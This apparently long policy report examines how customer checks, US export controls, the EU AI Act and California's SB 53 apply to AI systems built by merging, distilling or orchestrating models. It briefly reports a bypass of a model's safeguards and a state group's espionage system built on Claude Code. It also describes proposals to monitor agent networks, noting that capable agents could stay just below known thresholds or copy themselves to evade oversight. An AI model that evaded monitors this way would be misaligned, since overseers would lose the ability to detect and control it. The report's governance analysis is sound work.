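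Wider checks would also exclude people with good reasons to use the models. Individual researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, however skilled they are. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories, and it won't manually override a failed verification. A customer whom one seller wrongly rejects can currently try another, but if sellers shared their decisions, one mistaken warning could lead all of them to close the customer's accounts.

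The checks reduce the privacy of everyone who goes through them, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Gadget Review notes that Persona collects facial geometry, which counts as biometric data. Monitoring usually requires the developer to keep customers' requests, which a hospital or law firm may find unacceptable. Stricter checks can also harm people who aren't customers. Qian describes a market in other people's identities, some obtained from people in poorer countries, who may face the consequences if a criminal reuses their identity.

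*Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the grey market is the natural result of regional bans. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8 costs $7.50 per million output tokens through some of the more reputable relays, and that the open-weight GLM-5.2 struggles to compete even at about $4.20. Closing the relays could therefore send customers to Chinese developers, an outcome American policymakers don't want.

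Those customers could also avoid customer checks by downloading an open-weight model. Checks on hosted models are therefore most useful for abilities that open-weight models don't have yet. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had about five months before GLM-5.3 offered the same kind of skill. A delay like that can justify vetting a small group of customers, but it is a weaker reason to collect ID and purchase records from every chatbot user.

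## Do export controls reach models, access and combinations?

Developers have less choice about whom they serve under export controls than under their own customer checks, because knowingly selling without a required licence is a crime.

### How American export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require an export licence for certain goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items and gives each one a code. Whether a listed item needs a licence usually depends on its destination. A chip that a company can ship to Britain without a licence may need one for China.

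Under this law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. "Technology" here means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. If a company in Texas lets a Chinese engineer on its staff read restricted designs, it has made a "deemed export" to China. Permanent US residents don't count as foreign persons.

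End-use rules cover many items that aren't on the list. A pump that needs no licence for a dairy may need one if the exporter knows that the customer will use it to make chemical weapons. Commerce can also privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, using an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it announced broader restrictions.

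### The weight control that nobody enforced

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips. The new entry, 4E091, covered what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (dual-use items have both civilian and military uses). The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which few if any models had reached at the time. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the control would have covered fewer models as open-weight ones improved.

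The rule also covered some models trained abroad, through a "foreign direct product" provision for weights described in Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Such provisions apply American law to something made in another country because its maker used American technology, in this case controlled chips. The rule also included a warning to US cloud providers to be careful when they trained an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and handed over the weights.

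Even if fully enforced, the rule would have done little to stop anyone from assembling a composite. It exempted open-weight specialist models, and a foreign customer could still have rented a closed model through an API, because the rule controlled a model's weights but not its use.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when a new rule removed both the entry for model weights and the accompanying foreign direct product provision, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

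### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before it could export its Fable and Mythos models or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Press reports suggested that another American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their unrestricted cyber abilities. Anthropic said the reported weakness was minor and that other models had similar ones. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

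The letter also affected companies that had built Anthropic's models into their own systems. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that these companies might need controls on autonomous agents and on any system that routes prompts or code to a restricted model. An orchestrator does this kind of routing, so an American firm that ran one would have had to consider the nationality of everyone whose request might reach Fable, including people who didn't know Fable was involved.

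Two weeks later, in a second letter dated June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. The department ended the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

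*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to agree in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick said he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

In the same week, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. For a few days, the US government was restricting the newest models of two leading American developers, but it had used export law against only one of them. This weakens Sakana AI's claim that Fugu avoids the risk of export controls, because informal government requests can also limit access to a pool of American models.

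### Is using a model remotely an export?

According to Mayer Brown, the letter to Anthropic claimed two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

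Both grounds have problems. Under the act, technology has to be necessary for developing, producing or using something else, as a centrifuge's blueprint is for building that centrifuge. Fable is useful for many things, but it's hard to name one that nobody could make without it, and the letter didn't name one. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country, including Canada. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this basis.

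A further objection is that Anthropic's foreign customers never received the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this applied where users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A person who sends Fable a question and gets an answer seems to fit this description.

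The government could reply that an answer may contain controlled technology. If a model wrote out a restricted design for a missile part, sending that answer abroad might be an export even though the weights never moved. But this argument supports controls only on such answers, not a licence requirement for a Canadian programmer who uses Fable to tidy up a spreadsheet.

Congress has considered settling the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to items under its authority. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power. That is awkward for the government's position in June, although an agency that asks for clearer authority is not necessarily admitting that it has none.

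The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December lawmakers agreed to add three other bills on chip exports to the annual defence package: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. If the Remote Access Security Act doesn't also pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

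A court could also have answered the question. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company, sued the government in Washington. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the judge to strike down the directive and planned to seek a temporary order blocking its enforcement.

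The government withdrew the directive a week later, which left the judge with nothing to strike down. Courts often dismiss such cases, but Lutnick's warning that he might restore the restrictions gives Legion an argument for continuing the case. No court seems to have decided whether the directive was lawful, so the department could issue another one on the same grounds.

### The November rule on rented chips

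The most recent change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns computing power and took effect on November 19. Chinese companies already couldn't buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but many rented time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

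A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that many H100s would take about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the old weight control used as its threshold.

The rule is about chips, but it can affect access to models. Holland & Knight point out that it also covers a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains or provides models for a Chinese company. A Singaporean firm that ran an open-weight model for Alibaba on enough American chips could therefore trigger the licence requirement. Access through an intermediary also counts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

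If the model runs on servers in Virginia, nobody has exported any chips, so the rule doesn't seem to apply. The old advice that remote use of software is not an export now covers fewer cases, but according to Legal 500, the rule has not ended it.

This rule has the same legal weakness as the letter to Anthropic. WilmerHale question whether the bureau can regulate the service of providing computing power without a change in the law. The bureau says part of the restriction isn't new. Since October 2023, its rules have required a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and it now claims that this always covered chips in other countries that mainly serve a Chinese company remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim, comparing it to the discovery of a toaster that had been on the counter for years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim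 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable".

### A buyer in Chile

Suppose a software company in Chile downloads two open-weight models, one specialized in coding and one in chemistry. It also pays an American developer for API access to a third model and writes its own orchestrator to direct all three.

| Part | Does US export law control it? | What could change the answer |
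|---|---|---|
| Two open-weight specialists | No, if the weights count as published | A licence that restricts who may receive the weights |
| Hosted access to the third model | Not according to the bureau's published advice | A letter like the one in June 2026 |
| Orchestrator written in Chile | No | Controlled American code or technology inside it |
| Advanced American chips | Yes, but shipping them to Chile normally needs no licence | A Chinese parent company, or large Chinese customers |
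| The three models working together | No entry on the list covers this | A new entry, plus some American content to justify applying it |

Export law excludes most technology and software that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A model under the Apache licence easily meets this test. It is less clear whether a model does if its custom licence limits who may pass the weights on, or to whom. American law would in any case have little authority over the Chilean buyer if a Chinese company developed and published the model.

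End-use rules don't help much here, because they generally apply only to items that fall under the export regulations, and published weights don't. However, the regulations also restrict what Americans may do to support weapons programmes or certain foreign military intelligence services, even when no controlled item is involved, and this could cover the work of joining models. An American engineer who knowingly merged two free models for Chinese military intelligence could need a licence, while a Chilean engineer doing the same job would not.

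The hosted model is the easiest part for Washington to cut off. The Commerce Department could send the model's developer a letter, and the developer would have to close the Chilean account or apply for a licence. The buyer would keep the two specialists and the orchestrator, and could replace the hosted model with another, perhaps from a different country.

If the Chilean company belonged to a Chinese group, the specialists and the orchestrator would still be uncontrolled. Hosted access would depend mainly on each seller's own ownership rules, as it did for the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. But the company would now need a licence to buy advanced chips, and any it rented would count towards the November limit.

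A composite can stay far below that limit. Sakana AI's researchers trained their orchestrator Conductor on two H100 chips, and the weights of Kimi K3, at one byte each, fit in the memory of 35. The limit of about 760 chips would therefore be a serious obstacle to training a frontier model from scratch, but not to joining models that already exist. (A small customer could still have trouble if the same data centre served other Chinese companies, since WilmerHale describe the count as covering the access that such companies receive there.)

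### Does joining the parts create a controlled item?

A foreign product that contains American parts normally falls under US export controls only if its controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. Parts count as controlled only if they would themselves need a licence for that destination.

Suppose model weights were still on the control list, and the Chilean company paid $2 million for a licensed copy of a controlled American model and merged it with a model of its own. If the merged model were worth $10 million, the controlled share would be 20%. The company could then send it to most countries without US permission, but not to Iran. With the two open-weight specialists in the original example, the controlled share is zero.

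This arithmetic works better for machines than for merged models. The American pump in a Chilean machine is a separate object with a price, but after two models are averaged, every number in the file comes partly from each. A free model also has no price, so it could supply most of the merged model's ability without counting toward its value.

For some items the percentage doesn't matter. The November rule applies to advanced American chips even after someone builds them into a foreign product. Morrison Foerster call this a "see-through" provision. If the bureau put weights back on the list with a similar provision, any merged model that included a controlled model would fall under American law, however small the controlled model's share.

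Distillation raises a different problem because the student contains none of the teacher's weights. A foreign direct product rule is the more promising tool here, since it depends on how a product was made rather than what it contains. The bureau might argue that a student trained on Fable's answers is a direct product of Fable. The student's owner could reply that it is a product of the training program, the chips and a lot of other data, and that the answers were only text. Nobody has tested this argument in court, and no foreign direct product rule currently covers model weights.

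Orchestration leaves export officials even less to control, because the models stay separate and exchange only questions and answers. It creates no new file to classify, and nothing leaves Chile unless the company sells the system or its answers abroad.

Export law can control combinations when the performance of their parts can be added together. The list has long included equipment for linking processors whose combined performance exceeds a limit. The November rule does the same for linked data centres, so two sites that supply 7 million and 6 million units to Chinese companies count as one site that supplies 13 million. This prevents a supplier from staying under the limit by splitting its chips between buildings.

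A regulator cannot determine what a composite can do by counting its models. In Nielsen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored worse when it directed seven models than when it worked alone. Someone has to test the finished system, which in this example is on a private computer in Chile.

### Europe and China

The European Union's common list of dual-use items has no entry for AI models as such, and software in the public domain is mostly exempt. Member states can require a licence for unlisted items that are meant for weapons of mass destruction or, in embargoed countries, for military use. A special provision also covers cyber-surveillance tools, so a narrow model built to track dissidents could need an export licence even when a far more capable general model does not.

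Since June, the European debate has been more about losing access than about restricting it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over Anthropic's models a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI supply.

China requires licences for exporting some AI technologies. In 2020 it added several to its list of restricted technologies, including personalised recommendations based on data analysis. Many observers connected this change with the possible sale of TikTok. The entries describe particular uses of AI and don't seem to cover general language models as a category, and Chinese developers keep publishing the weights of their best models. If the Chilean company replaced its American model with one of these, it would no longer depend on a seller that the US government can order to cut it off.

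## Do laws written for single models cover a combination?

Laws on advanced AI mostly apply to the company that trained a model, and they determine which models to cover by the computing power, or compute, used in training. Other companies may have paid for a great deal of the compute used to train the parts of a composite model. Whether a law covers the composite therefore depends on whose compute counts and who is legally responsible for the result.

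### What Europe counts as a general model

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, however its developer distributes it. Few developers could tell whether their model meets this definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

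A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or models the weather isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. A versatile model below the threshold can still qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can classify a model trained with less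 compute the same way if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change counts as significant if it used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the test uses a third of the relevant compute threshold instead. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the test is hard to meet so that most people who adapt models don't take on a provider's duties.

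In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick advises companies to keep a running total of their changes to a model, because many small changes could add up to a new model.

### Whose compute counts?

When a developer merges models by combining their weights, the European Commission explicitly counts the compute that trained those weights towards the new model's total. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, enough for the presumption of systemic risk.

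However, models that merge well usually share a base, and the guidelines do not specify whether to count the base's training compute once or once per specialist. Suppose someone merges twelve lightly tuned specialists from a base that took 10²⁴ operations to train. The total is about 10²⁴ if the base counts once, but 1.2 × 10²⁵ if it counts twelve times, in which case the merged model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Counting it once makes more sense, because the base was trained only once.

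FlexOlmo, the model assembled from separately trained modules, shows how low the total can be. The guidelines estimate the training compute of ordinary language models as

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

This gives 4.2 × 10²² for FlexOlmo's public model, which has seven billion weights and was trained on one trillion tokens. The seven private modules add at most about 2.4 × 10²², so the full system took less than 10²³ operations, although it handles news, code, mathematics and much else. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that an earlier draft of the guidelines set the threshold at 10²², which FlexOlmo would have exceeded. The Commission raised the figure because the models below 10²³ on its list came from non-commercial researchers. The FlexOlmo version with a stronger base, trained on four trillion tokens, exceeds both thresholds.

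For distillation, by contrast, the student's developer need not count the compute that trained the teacher, but must count the compute that generated the teacher's answers, including discarded ones, if those answers aren't public. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported averaged 2,000 tokens each, and the teacher used a trillion weights per token at about two operations per weight, they would add 6.4 × 10²² operations to the student's total. That is less than 1% of the systemic-risk threshold, regardless of how much the student learned. If the teacher is closed, the developer would also have to guess its size to calculate this figure.

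Still, counting all of the teacher's training would be worse, because a small phone model distilled from a frontier model would then be presumed to be one of the most advanced models in the world.

### One product built two ways

Suppose a company in Lyon wants to sell an assistant for hospitals' legal departments. It could merge a legal model and a medical model tuned from the same open-weight base. Training that base, which has eight billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the merged model easily passes the general-purpose threshold.

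It is less clear whether the merged model has a provider. Tuning each specialist on five billion tokens took 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the amount that would make the tuner a provider. Averaging the two files takes almost no compute. If only the tuning and averaging count as the modification, the Lyon company isn't a provider either. The base model's developer is still the provider of that model, but it had no part in the merge.

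On another reading, the company added a second model's weights, so the merging rule counts all the compute used to train that model. The modification would then equal 100% of the original's compute, far more than a third. The guidelines don't settle which reading is right, though the first fits better when the models share a base. The Commission could also ignore the rule of thumb and ask whether the merge significantly changed what the model can do. It chose the one-third figure because it expected that much compute to bring a significant change, but merging can change a model with hardly any compute.

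In the other version, the company rents three general models and writes an orchestrator to direct them. Each model's developer is the provider of that model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* concludes that a company integrating a model into a system probably won't have to follow the rules for general-purpose models, although it must follow any that apply to AI systems. Tuning a small open-weight model as the orchestrator would take too little compute to change this.

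| | Merged weights | Orchestrator over rented models |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a new general-purpose model? | Yes | Not from joining the models |
| Which compute counts? | All the training behind the merged weights | Each model's own, separately |
| Who is the provider? | Probably nobody for the merged model, possibly the Lyon company | Each rented model's developer, for its own model |
| What must the Lyon company do? | Follow any rules for AI systems, plus the model rules if it is a provider | Follow any rules for AI systems |

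One exception applies to the orchestrator. If the company got a model outside the EU from a developer that had clearly excluded the EU market, it becomes that model's provider when it sells the assistant in Europe. It would then have to document a model that it rents and can't inspect.

A buyer that uses a composite only internally usually hasn't put it on the market, but internal use counts as doing so if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that used a merged model to decide on loans could be covered, while someone who experimented with the same file at home would not be.

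An earlier proposal would have treated some merges more strictly. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an explainer on a website about the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, describes a proposed test that added the original model's compute to the modifier's. If the total crossed the systemic-risk threshold, the modifier would have become a provider, however small its own share. The final guidelines use only the one-third rule.

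### California's thresholds

California's SB 53 has a higher compute threshold, applying to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The merged model from Lyon falls below that threshold by a factor of more than 100. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* adds that a company is a "large frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of over $500 million in the previous year.

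The law is aimed at catastrophes, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage. The bill that became New York's RAISE Act was narrower and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

SB 53 could arguably be read to cover composites. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An orchestrator and its workers fit that description. But to be covered, they would also have to be a foundation model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and it's hard to justify adding up the training compute of models that different companies built at different times. Even if a court did so, a small firm would not have the duties reserved for large developers.

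The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier bill lists combining a covered model with other software as one way of modifying it after training. That would have described an orchestrator, but only one that used a covered model, which in most cases meant a model that cost over $100 million to train. The bill would not have covered a collection of cheap specialist models.

Any rule covering composites would have to be workable. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53's listed factors include how hard it is to determine who is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does fairly well on both counts, since developers plan large training runs in advance. It works badly for a composite, because the builder may not know how much compute went into the parts, and outsiders may not know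 which parts it has.

### Ability that comes after training

Thresholds on training compute don't account for abilities that a model gains after training. Goemans and colleagues group the sources of these gains into three types. Inference gain comes from using more computation on each answer. Systems gain comes from tools, narrow tuning and software that coordinates several models. Asset gain comes from things the developer never had, such as a government's classified data or its list of undisclosed software flaws.

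An orchestrator can produce the first two kinds of gain at once, since it coordinates models and runs several of them per question. Once someone has found a good way to coordinate models, others can copy it for free. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that in 2025 built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage. Asset gain worries most regulators less because few organisations hold such assets, but it is the hardest to test for because the developer can't get those assets.

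*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is running, finds that the existing thresholds ignore computation at that stage. FlexOlmo's extra computation per answer, for example, does not count toward them. Ansari suggests that a system trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if it used enough computation on each question. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the size of the effect surely varies by task. This possibility explains why Ansari treats the thresholds as a useful first screen but not a complete set of rules.

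### Rules for systems, companies, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for individual models and add others around them.

| Approach | What it would involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| System governance | Builders of unusually capable systems test them and add safeguards | Finding those builders among a huge number of harmless ones |
| Entity governance | Companies set up reporting channels and safety committees, and might need to register | Open-weight models and scattered developers have no single responsible company |
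| Agent governance | Agents get identities, limits on access and rules for communicating | Tests of one agent miss what several do together |
| Cloud governance | Providers check customers and look for dangerous use | Privacy, cost and coordination between providers |

System governance fits composites best because it puts the duty on whoever joined the models, who may be the only party able to test the combination. Developers of the component models would help by publishing what they tested and what their tests left out. Product liability and consumer law already impose some of this duty, though they usually deal with harm to customers rather than with customers who want to do harm.

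Entity governance would apply to Sakana AI but not to an anonymous group with its own copies of open-weight models. It could also favour big companies, which can afford a licensing process, and become a form-filling exercise.

Besides checking customers, a cloud provider could scan some requests for signs of misuse or look for unusual surges in computation. Neither signal is strong alone. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining them, so that a suspicious request together with a surge might justify checking the logs, unless a verified user had a good reason for both. A security firm's composite model would cause the same surge as an attacker's, and a merged model no bigger than its parts might cause no surge.

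Ansari is more optimistic about the technology. Of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, checking or restricting models in use, Ansari rates 15 as having a commercial basis, meaning that companies already sell the underlying technology. The ratings don't measure whether it resists a determined opponent, and none of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a state that runs the models itself. The ratings also rest on evidence from four vendors and mostly on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed on five. The ratings exclude models that people run on their own hardware, so they are little reassurance about composites built from downloaded parts.

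Critics object that these proposals are premature, and fear that a patchwork of weak rules would use up attention that should go to frontier developers. Goemans and colleagues accept most of the practical difficulties and don't claim that every proposal could start now. They answer that regulators who wait until model-level rules have plainly failed will have nothing ready. That argument justifies research and trials, but not yet imposing duties.

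### Watching a network for general ability

Tomašev and colleagues, who think general ability may first appear in a network of agents, propose four layers of safeguards in the hope that a failure in one won't spread to the others:

- A controlled market where agents trade services, with gates to the outside world, identities tied to legal owners, and circuit breakers that slow or stop activity when it becomes erratic.
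- Minimum standards for each agent, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to shut it down.
- Monitoring by people and software, with regular attempts to break the system and tools for tracing failures.
- Outside rules on liability, insurance, concentrated power and international standards. The law could hold a group of agents responsible as one body, much as it does a company.

The monitoring layer includes a way to detect emerging general ability. An overseer would map the network, with agents as points and their exchanges as lines, and look for a cluster of agents that keep working together and exchange unusually large amounts of information. The overseer would also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve. A sudden improvement would be most worrying if the group that improved was also acquiring resources and coordinating more closely.

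The map alone would produce many false alarms. A company's invoice-processing agents also form a stable, busy cluster, but they can only process invoices. Someone has to test a cluster on unfamiliar tasks before calling it general. There may be no clear moment when a cluster becomes general, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest following trends as well as thresholds. They would keep some thresholds secret, because capable agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. Agents that copy themselves, disappear or create helpers would make the map harder to read.

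This is a design for a future market, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It needs an operator who can see the exchanges between agents, and a powerful company or the agents could capture that operator. A private composite has no such operator, and each seller sees only its own part. Tomašev and colleagues also concentrate on networks that become general without anyone intending it, reasoning that people who build one deliberately can add safeguards. That reasoning doesn't address a buyer who wants to avoid safeguards.

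### Would rules on developers be enough?

The argument against regulating integrators starts from the claim that the base model limits what a composite can do. Tests of orchestrators mostly support this claim. Fugu-Ultra, for instance, only slightly outperformed its best worker models, so rules on those models' developers would already address most of the danger.

Imposing duties on every integrator would also be wasteful. Goemans and colleagues agree that most products built on large models, such as language-learning apps and customer-service agents, don't advance what AI can do. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 companies combine models, ten of them produce something notably more dangerous than its parts, and a proper evaluation costs €50,000. Testing everyone would cost €500 million, or €50 million for each dangerous system found, and the real cost per system could easily be higher.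 Ansari cites researchers who would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating companies further down the chain.

This argument is convincing for composites of rented frontier models, because the developers have legal duties and control access. It is weaker for open-weight parts, because the developer can't supervise what people later join to them. Rules on general models also don't cover every dangerous part. A protein-structure predictor could take 10²⁴ operations to train and still be too narrow for the EU's general-purpose rules. If someone pairs it with a capable open-weight general model, the general model's developer has duties but may never have tested the pair.

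A better trigger for integrators' obligations would be a measured gain in a dangerous field. Goemans and colleagues single out systems optimised for coding, AI research and cybersecurity. A builder in one of these fields could be required to compare the composite with its strongest component, and to test further only if the gain was large. An invoice-processing company would not have to do either. This requirement would add little work for companies like Sakana AI, which publish such comparisons to attract customers.

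It would still miss a builder who hides the composite. For that case, Goemans and colleagues recommend measures that make an attack harder whatever model the attacker has. For example, the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers with robust screening. A supplier can screen every order without knowing whether one model or several designed the sequence.
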